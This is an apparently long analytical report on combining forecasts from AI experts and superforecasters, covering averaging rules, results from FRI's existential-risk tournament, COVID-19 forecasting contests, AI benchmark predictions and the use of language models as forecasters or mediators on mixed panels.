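In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022), the same researchers examined how pooling forecasts affects bias, information and noise. Plain averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, the reduction in noise improved the expected Brier score by 0.07, but averaging also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by 0.02.

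Averaging forecasts loses information because it doesn't combine the facts behind them. Suppose two forecasters are asked whether two coin tosses both came up heads. One knows that the first did, and the other knows that the second did. Each says 50%, so the average is 50%, although between them they know that the answer is 100%. The same can happen on a mixed panel, where a researcher may know that a new training method works and a superforecaster may know how slowly hospitals adopt software. Someone has to read both explanations to combine those facts.

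### Pooling forecasts that are far apart

When two probabilities are close together, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. It matters a great deal for 20% and 0.12%, the final medians of the two camps in FRI's 2023 study:

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.1% | One camp is right, and each is equally likely to be |
| Average of probits | 2.6% | The camps err equally in opposite directions on a scale based on the bell curve |
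| Median of all 22 people | 2.2% | Only the order of the forecasts matters, not how extreme they are |
| Average of log odds | 1.7% | The camps err by the same factor in opposite directions |

For the last rule, the two camps' log odds are −1.39 and −6.72. Their average is −4.06, which converts to odds of 0.0173 and a probability of 1.7%. Each camp's odds differ from the combined odds by a factor of about 14.

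The median depends on just two people, though it looks like a compromise between the groups. It lies halfway between the most worried skeptic, at 2%, and the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%.

The plain average has a known bias near 0% and 100%. If the right answer is 1%, a careless forecaster can be 20 points too high but at most one point too low, so the average of many noisy forecasts will be too high. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging probits almost entirely avoided this problem in the geopolitical tournaments. Like probits, log odds stretch the ends of the scale.

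Averaging log odds has the opposite weakness, because it gives tiny probabilities great influence. If the skeptics had said 0.00012% instead of 0.12%, the plain average would still be about 10%, but the average of log odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.055%. FRI's surveys of the public showed that people are bad at telling such small numbers apart.

The right way to average the two camps' forecasts depends on why they disagree. Averaging log odds makes sense if the camps share a view of the world and differ because of random error, but their disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about how the world changes. Someone who cannot tell which assumptions are right should average the probabilities themselves, weighting each camp by how much they trust it. With a 20% weight on the concerned camp, the result is 4.1%.

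The choice of averaging method can decide a policy question. In Clancy's study of faster science, the tournament experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. A plain average of the two would be about 70 times the superforecasters' figure, and an average of log odds about 12 times.

Some methods push the pooled forecast further from a common starting point, on the theory that people with different evidence should be more confident once they combine it. The two AI camps have no common starting point. Pushing the forecast away from 50% would lower the pooled risk estimate, while pushing it away from a base rate of 0.1% would raise it.

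### Why discussion can reduce the gain

When panelists exchange arguments, they start relying on the same facts. If one of those facts is wrong, both groups make the same error, and r rises. Suppose discussion raises r from 0.3 to 0.8 but leaves the spreads at 10 and 15. The error of the best mix then rises from 9.3 to 10, the same as the stronger group's alone, so adding the weaker group doesn't help.

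But discussion may also make each group more accurate. If it cuts the spreads to 9 and 10 while raising r to 0.8, the best mix has a spread of 8.9, down from 9.3. Pooling now reduces the better group's spread by only 0.1, compared with 0.7 before, because the groups have already learned from each other. A smaller gain from pooling therefore doesn't prove that discussion did harm.

Davis-Stober and colleagues cite research in which people's estimates became more alike after they saw each other's, and the crowd could become less accurate. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*, estimates within a group became strongly correlated after discussion, yet errors fell overall. In the geopolitical tournaments, Satopää and colleagues found that averaging had less noise left to remove when forecasters worked in teams. Their more complex method, which tries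 to combine separate pieces of information, did worse than averaging probits when nearly everyone came from the same team, because it treated leftover noise as private knowledge.

Organisers can measure r only by comparing the two groups' errors over many resolved questions. A wide gap between the groups after a debate does not mean that r is low, because one group can give higher forecasts than the other on every question while both are too high on the same questions and too low on the rest. If organisers keep the private forecasts from before the debate, they can also pool the early and late forecasts separately and see which pool scores better.

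## Evidence on whether mixed panels beat either group alone

Formulas can show when a mixed panel ought to beat experts or superforecasters alone, but few researchers have tested whether real panels do. Such a test needs to compare a mixed pool with a pool of experts and a pool of forecasters, all the same size. Many studies instead compare experts with trained forecasters, which shows which group is more accurate but not whether to combine them. Many others compare a pooled forecast with the individuals in the pool, but the pool is usually more accurate whoever is in it, so these studies don't show whether mixing helps.

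A mixed panel can beat either group alone just because it is larger, since averaging more forecasts cancels more individual error. Suppose ten experts and ten forecasters all make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 10. The error of either group's average then has a standard deviation of 10/√10, or 3.2, compared with 2.2 for the average of all 20 people. A panel of 20 experts would do just as well as the mixed panel.

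No published study of AI forecasts seems to have compared mixed panels with AI experts alone or trained forecasters alone. The closest is a study of COVID-19 forecasts in the UK, which used pools of unequal size.

### The tournament's first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. These questions covered subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated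 members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Easy questions may explain some of this parity. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and nearly everyone scores well on those. Individual participants did not beat either a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend.

The median forecast of the participants, who had debated for months, beat the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which puts it ahead of about 84% of participants if scores are normally distributed. On these questions, FRI found weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change and no evidence that it beat an extrapolation of past data.

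That gain is the crowd's improvement over its individual members, and any crowd of that size would probably have improved somewhat. FRI could isolate the effect of mixing by repeatedly drawing 15 experts and 15 superforecasters at random, then comparing their combined median with the medians of 30 experts alone and 30 superforecasters alone.

Equal accuracy makes a mixture more attractive. Suppose two events both happen. Experts gave them 60% and 20%, and superforecasters gave them 20% and 60%. Each group has an average Brier score of 0.40, but the average forecast is 40% for both events, which scores a better 0.36. Averaging improves the score whenever two equally accurate forecasts differ, as Scott Page's rule implies. If the two groups' medians were as evenly matched as their members, an equal-weight average of the medians would have beaten both, though only slightly where the groups mostly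 agreed.

The experts' forecasts were closer on AI, but the superforecasters' were closer on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

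### Four AI benchmarks

The tournament included questions on three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (reading long passages). It also had a question about an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the average of the two. The Brier scores treat each percentage as a single forecast.

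| | Experts | Superforecasters | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Mean probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Mean Brier score | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

On MATH, the experts score (1 − 0.214)² = 0.618 and the superforecasters score (1 − 0.093)² = 0.823. The average forecast scores 0.717, better than the superforecasters and worse than the experts. This is hardly better than the expected score of 0.720 from choosing one group by coin toss. Averaging the log odds instead gives a forecast of 14.3% and a score of 0.734, slightly worse than the coin toss.

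A mixture of the two groups' forecasts cannot beat both groups on a single yes-or-no question, because the outcome is scored as 0 or 1 and both probabilities fall on the same side of it. It can beat both only over a set of questions where each group is closer on some. On these four questions, the experts were closer every time, and both groups gave the outcome less than a 50% chance.

The results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but it is hard to say by how much. The experts gave the actual outcomes of the four questions between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. The questions are far from independent, because one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could spoil all four forecasts. If they effectively count as one question, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1, whereas if they were independent, the ratios would multiply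 to about 65 to 1.

The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, both in AI and in two climate technologies, hydrogen and carbon capture, but the change came only in AI. The experts' lead on AI may therefore reflect either knowledge or a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

Both groups were also cautious about how much companies would spend on training AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with figures from Epoch, which tracks trends in AI. Epoch put annual growth in spending at 34% to 91%, the superforecasters at 6% to 11% and the experts at 6% to 20%. Spending doubles in under two and a half years at 34% annual growth, compared with nearly seven years at 11%. The experts had started well above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts during the debate. If spending grew by at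 least 34% a year, the debate made their forecasts less accurate. About a third of these experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general, so the figures may understate what AI specialists expected.

An older series of forecasts suggests that specialists corrected their mistakes faster. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of MATH and MMLU scores in 2021, and a year later the actual scores were far higher than the forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compared them with forecasts from the commissioned forecasters, Metaculus and the tournament's participants. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated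 progress. Having just seen the first forecasts fail may have helped Steinhardt as much as technical knowledge did.

### COVID-19 and the closest test

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest to testing a mixed pool. In a public contest over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, 90 people forecast the UK's reported cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Twenty-one called themselves experts because they had worked in infectious disease modelling or a related field. Bosse and colleagues compared the median of all the forecasts with separate medians for experts and non-experts.

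They used the weighted interval score, which penalises a forecast for giving wide ranges and for missing the outcome. Lower is better. They calculated it once in plain numbers, so that the weeks with the most cases counted most, and once in logarithms, which measure proportional errors. In the table, the mixed pool always scores 1, so a figure above 1 means that the single group did worse:

| | Experts, 2 weeks ahead | Non-experts, 2 weeks ahead | Experts, 4 weeks ahead | Non-experts, 4 weeks ahead |
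|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, plain numbers | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Cases, logarithms | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Deaths, plain numbers | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Deaths, logarithms | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The mixed pool beat both groups in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was forecasting deaths four weeks ahead in plain numbers, where the experts alone did 5% better.

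Much of this advantage could come from the mixed panel's larger size. In a typical week the experts' median rested on eight forecasts, the non-experts' on ten or eleven, and the mixed panel's on about 19. If the forecasters' errors were unrelated, going from eight forecasts to 19 would cut the error by 35%, more than any gap in the table. The forecasters were following the same epidemic, so their errors were surely related and the effect of size was smaller, but it could still account for gaps of 3% to 8%.

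Thirteen weeks are also too few for firm conclusions. The mixed pool beat the experts by less than 3,000 on cases two weeks ahead, while its own score averaged about 40,000 with a standard deviation of 69,000. The experts looked better calibrated than the mixed pool on cases, but only by one week. Their 50% ranges contained the outcome in six of the 13 weeks (46%), compared with five (38%) for the mixed pool and four (31%) for non-experts.

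The non-experts were volunteers who had responded to announcements on Twitter and in the researchers' networks, not superforecasters, and most submitted a forecast only once. If untrained volunteers did improve the experts' forecasts, people with proven records might improve them more. Bosse and colleagues published the individual forecasts, so anyone could rerun the comparison with pools of equal size.

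The same contest provides a cleaner example of mixing two kinds of forecast. Participants could predict cases and deaths directly, or predict how many people each infected person would infect and let a computer model work out the rest. For deaths two weeks ahead, the model-based forecasts were about twice as bad as the direct ones. The pool's error was measured relative to that of an official combination of computer models, so lower scores were better. Adding the model-based forecasts improved the pool's score slightly, from 0.99 to 0.97, when deaths were scored on a logarithmic scale, but worsened it from 0.89 to 1.06 when the raw numbers were scored. Whether a weak group helps can therefore depend on which errors the scoring method weights most.

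*A consensus of probabilistic predictions by experts and trained forecasters* (McAndrew, 2020) describes a panel of nine infectious disease experts and 11 trained forecasters who predicted when US regulators would approve a COVID-19 vaccine, how effective it would be and when 100 million doses would be available. In September 2020, before the final trial results, their pooled forecast gave dates that McAndrew considered reasonable and implied that manufacturers might need only 18 weeks to make 100 million doses. The panel was useful because computer models had little data on such questions. However, a few one-time events, such as the approval of a first vaccine, cannot show whether the mixed panel predicted better than either group would have alone.

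McAndrew's later work had many more forecasts but tested different things. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) pooled the forecasts of 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open on 33 questions about the US epidemic. The pooled forecast was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual forecasts overall, and 75% of those on deaths. It missed weekly deaths by 7% on average, while a combination of up to 48 computer models missed by 10%. On weekly cases, the average errors were almost equal, at 33.5% for the pooled forecast and 32.8% for the models. These results support pooling, but the study did not divide the users by expertise.

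McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, invited 16 infectious disease experts to forecast alongside Metaculus users. They wanted to know whether adding human forecasts to computer models beat the models alone. Because the human forecasts came from both the experts and the other users, that comparison cannot show what either group contributed.

A pool of specialists might need outsiders, as forecasts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic show. In mid-March 2020, 18 American experts in infectious disease modelling predicted the number of reported US cases. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that their combined 80% range was 7,061 to 24,180 for 22 March, when the actual count was 33,404, and 10,500 to 81,500 for 29 March, when it was 139,061. Adding more experts of the same kind would probably not have helped. Adding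 members of the public might not have helped either, because in a British study from the same period they were less accurate than experts, who themselves underestimated the epidemic.

### Intelligence analysts and amateur forecasters

In the best-known comparison in geopolitics, the Good Judgment Project's blended forecasts beat the intelligence analysts' prediction market by 34.7% over 139 questions. Analysts chose which questions to trade on, so some may have been forecasting outside their region or speciality.

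The analysts may still have had something to add despite a lead that large. If the lead means that the blend's average squared error was 34.7% lower, its typical error was √0.653, or 81%, the size of the analysts'. By the rule for combining two forecasts, giving the analysts' market some weight would then improve on the blend alone if the correlation between the two sets of errors was below 0.81. That condition is hard to meet, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Averaging the two forecasts on the same 139 questions would settle whether the analysts had anything to add, and would need no new forecasting.

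*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores from the tournaments of 0.146 for pooled superforecasters and 0.195 for pooled regular forecasters. Both groups were generalists, so the difference shows the value of selecting people for accuracy, not of adding specialists.

### AI forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

More recent scores come from people who already followed AI closely. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

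| End of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

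Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through AI Digest's own social media posts and newsletter. They were a fairly similar group of people, and they forecast benchmark results well without a group of superforecasters to help them. Their task was also easier than that of the 2022 tournament's participants, who had to forecast further ahead and did so before ChatGPT was released.

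The same crowd did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. It expected only about half of the companies' eventual revenue and three times as much public concern as there was. It gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for cybersecurity, for models acting autonomously, and for biological and similar weapons, and all three ratings rose. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Generalists might have helped on revenue and public opinion, which are familiar subjects for economic and political forecasters, but the survey did not score generalists separately.

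The LEAP panel includes both AI experts and trained forecasters, and some of its forecasts have already proved too low. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast less, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

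On these questions the experts did better than the superforecasters, but both were too slow. Averaging them would have repeated the result on MATH.

AI researchers made a much larger mistake about mathematics, despite their specialist knowledge. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. LEAP's experts had come closer. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Experts in one study can evidently be far more accurate than experts in another, so a result about mixing one group of experts with superforecasters may not hold for a panel with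 different experts.

The heads of AI companies were the main group whose errors went the other way. Todd judged that what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. A pool of company leaders and superforecasters might therefore have been more accurate than either group alone. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and the leaders have a commercial interest in promising fast progress. Still, organisers who want errors to cancel out may do better to add laboratory staff than academics who are only slightly more optimistic than the superforecasters.

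Scoring a forecast before its deadline can make forecasters look too cautious. If someone says AI will reach 32% by December 2026, a score of 40% in 2025 shows that the forecast was too low, but no score can show that it was too high until December 2026. A review in October will therefore find the underestimates first. This bias does not explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, and it does not affect forecasts that had reached their deadline. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But a fair comparison of the two groups has to wait until every question with the same deadline can be scored, including slow-moving ones such as employment, where most forecasters rightly expected little change.

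### Short-run accuracy and the risk to 2100

FRI found no sign that the tournament participants who forecast the near future best also agreed about extinction. Such agreement might have been a reason to give their view more weight. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, which measured accuracy over a single year, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

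A correlation near zero does not rule out a relationship. With about 110 people, roughly the number who stayed to the end of the tournament, chance alone could easily produce a correlation between −0.19 and 0.19. Measurement error would also shrink a real correlation. If scores on 38 questions correlate at only 0.5 with a person's true skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on extinction would show up as 0.15.

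Even a strong correlation would not have settled much. It would have shown what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, but none of them has been scored on this kind of event, so they could all be wrong.

The experts' lead on benchmarks supports their view of how fast AI would improve, but it is weaker support for their view of AI risk. Most of the dispute about extinction concerned what very capable AI would do, and a score on MATH is little evidence of that. Someone convinced by the benchmarks could reasonably expect powerful AI sooner without changing their estimate of what happens afterwards.

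Without evidence for more precise weights, weighting the two groups equally is a sensible starting point, and moderate departures from equal weights have a fairly small effect. The tournament's final medians for extinction from AI were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, which average to 1.7%. Giving the experts twice the superforecasters' weight raises this to 2.1%, and doing the reverse lowers it to 1.3%. Each change is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with a gap of 2.6 points between the groups. Anyone using the result for a decision should also check whether the decision would change at 3% or 0.38%.

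More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would favour the experts' view by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought a no was far more likely.

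## Language models as forecasters and mediators

AI systems built on large language models now forecast about as well as skilled people on ordinary questions about the next few months. Organisers could therefore add one to a mixed panel as a third kind of forecaster, or use one to help experts and superforecasters argue productively. Researchers have often compared these systems with skilled people but have hardly tested either use on a panel.

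### How close the scores are

FRI runs ForecastBench, a contest in which AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of riots. The rest are "market" questions from public forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. FRI compares the systems with superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Because the AI systems have answered different questions, FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty.

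*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take a year or so. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. FRI therefore called parity only "likely".

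LEAP's panelists had expected this to take longer. In the fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI has only drawn level so far, but if a system pulls clearly ahead in the next year, the superforecasters' median will have been the closest of the three.

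Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. These are the bot team's average scores per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
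| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference of 0.26 points is a statistical tie. Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. In the spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal.

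In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. Adding more bots to the bot team made it worse, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. Organisers who want AI forecasters should therefore pick a few with good records.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he withdrew that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can therefore work out base rates and details that people have to estimate by judgment. But AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, and they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters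 would make.

### Whether the systems copy market prices

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed FRI's result in *Not So Fast*. FRI gives entrants the market price on market questions, so a system can look skilled by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also objected that the human scores were two years old and came from people who had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on.

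FRI had reported the copying nine months earlier. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and they directed readers to a separate leaderboard for models that do not see prices. FRI does not seem to have answered Good Judgment directly, but it explained its scoring to a pseudonymous analyst. On each market question, FRI subtracts the error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, so an entrant can rank above the market only by beating that price.

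Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used this rule to work out what pure copying would earn. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026, on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
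| Cassi | 76.6 |

FRI's test models did little better than someone who always answers 50% when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. These models had no access to news, so an AI with a search engine can do better than this comparison suggests. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

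Copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score, but luck may explain part of it. Of the 527 entrants Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better only without that correction. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is good for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its standard in 2024, but weaker for Cassi, which FRI named because it had the highest score among hundreds of entrants. The highest scorer has usually been somewhat lucky. The superforecasters' score is based on 39 people and only 57 resolved market questions.

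The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the AI only matched the market and that its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this comparison, but on any panel, an AI that mostly restates market prices can be accurate without giving panelists information they couldn't look up.

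### Why parity does not settle long-run AI risk

The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. ForecastBench includes some longer-range questions, but FRI can score only those that have resolved. An AI forecaster's record, like a superforecaster's, therefore leaves out distant events.

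Debates about AI risk also depend on conditional forecasts, and FRI found that AI systems were worse at these than at ordinary questions. Companies already sell conditional forecasts made by AI. The specialists who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 expected AI to get better at them gradually, and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. FRI expects results from a new test within months.

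AI forecasters are especially unpromising for predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year, so adding an AI to a panel may repeat the error instead of offsetting it.

An AI is also a poor source of independent opinion on AI risk. The text used to train language models probably includes the XPT report and years of argument about extinction. If a model gives an estimate of 3%, that figure may come from analyzing the evidence or from repeating the tournament's median expert forecast. The model's developer also decides how to train it to discuss the dangers of AI, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

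Asking several different models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. If eight equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at 0.3, their average is as accurate as that of 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent forecasters. A study of peer review by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, described in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), found a similar loss. Eight models from different companies reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together they agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. The human ratings may have been wrong, but the result suggests that agreement among models doesn't confirm that they are right.

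Language models can share people's errors as well as each other's. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) found that models often mirrored human biases when responding to headlines chosen to provoke those biases.

Organisers could measure part of this dependence by adapting FRI's paired tests, which were run with and without the market price. They could ask the same model about AI risk twice, once with published expert forecasts in the prompt and once without. A large difference between the answers would show how easily those forecasts sway the model, but a small difference would prove little because the model may have learned the forecasts in training.

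### An AI-assisted dispute about minority faces

Language models have also helped opponents design a test of their disagreement. Barbara Mellers, who arbitrated the Linda study and facilitated the one on money and happiness, led a collaboration on how people perceive minorities. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the collaboration worked.

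People who look at a display of many faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to an ethnic minority. The two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate it further when that group is also a minority where they live. In an earlier experiment, described in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a minority made up 25% of the faces, and people overestimated Black minorities much more than White ones. That could be because Black people were a minority in the participants' own surroundings, or because something else about the faces drew attention.

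The collaboration went through these steps:

1. Language models extracted the competing claims and organised them.
2. The team used the results to identify the central disagreements.
3. The models generated first drafts of experiments to test the claims.
4. The human collaborators refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered them.
5. Both camps looked at the results and reported how confident they now were in the main hypotheses.

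The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority in the display and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. This separated the two explanations, because the same faces could belong to a local minority for some participants and a local majority for others. People again overestimated minorities, more so when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the camps saw these results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

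People made all the important judgments, including which of the AI's designs to develop, whether to approve the final versions and how to interpret the data. The disputants accepted the experiments as a fair test and their views moved closer together, but unlike FRI's two camps, they had new data that bore directly on their disagreement.

Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so we can't tell whether the AI saved time, improved the experiments or contributed to the convergence. In a trial, researchers could give some pairs of opponents an AI assistant and others a human one, then ask independent scientists to rate the designs without knowing which kind of assistant each pair had.

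Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. *LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, goes further and proposes that language models judge policy disputes, partly because people are less likely to accuse them of political bias. But a model's impartiality may depend on its task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models on scenarios about which people have no consensus. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side when asked to judge or debate. An organiser can reasonably ask a model to list what the two camps disagree about, but should be more careful about asking which camp is right.

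### Jobs for an AI on a mixed panel

Language models have been tested most as a third forecaster alongside experts and trained forecasters, though only on short-run questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from experts, Metaculus users and three companies' AI systems side by side, with the AI systems' reasons. The forecasts were made on different days, so their accuracy is hard to compare. No published study seems to have tested whether adding an AI improves the combined forecast of experts and superforecasters.

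An AI may be least useful where people disagree most. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, by Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, compared language models with a panel of breast cancer specialists and found that the models agreed with the panel mainly when its members agreed with one another. The paper suggests using AI answers to prompt discussion without giving the AI a vote. On a forecasting panel, the organisers could record the AI's forecast at the start and reveal its reasons only after everyone has given a private forecast. They could then score the pooled forecast with and without the AI's forecast.

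An AI could propose far more candidate cruxes than the 250 that people came up with in 2023. The minority-faces study is the nearest test, but its models drafted experiments, not forecasting questions. People would still have to estimate how much each answer would change their minds, because that requires conditional forecasting, which AI is weaker at.

Summarising each side is a safer job for a model, because the people being summarised can correct the result. FRI's staff condensed about a million words on AI from the 2022 tournament by hand. A model could produce a draft in minutes, and each camp could then approve or amend its own half. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* reports a randomised experiment on a related kind of help in divisive political conversations. An AI assistant suggested rewordings of messages, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. The conversations improved,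 and people became more willing to let opponents express their views. It is unknown whether such help makes forecasts more accurate.

An AI that challenges the group has shown less promise. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate argued against the majority but had little effect on how well groups used AI advice. Another system in the review let minority members send their opinions privately to an AI, which presented them as its own. That could help a junior panelist disagree with a famous researcher, but the others would not know that a colleague held the opinion.

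Checking consistency is mostly arithmetic, so ordinary software can check whether conditional forecasts average back to the overall forecast, as FRI's formula requires. A language model could also detect contradictions between differently worded questions. For example, someone might give a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 but a 10% chance that AI kills more than half of humanity by then. Nobody seems to have tried this on a mixed panel. Organisers could test it by showing the contradictions to a random half of the participants and seeing whether their later forecasts score better than the other half's.

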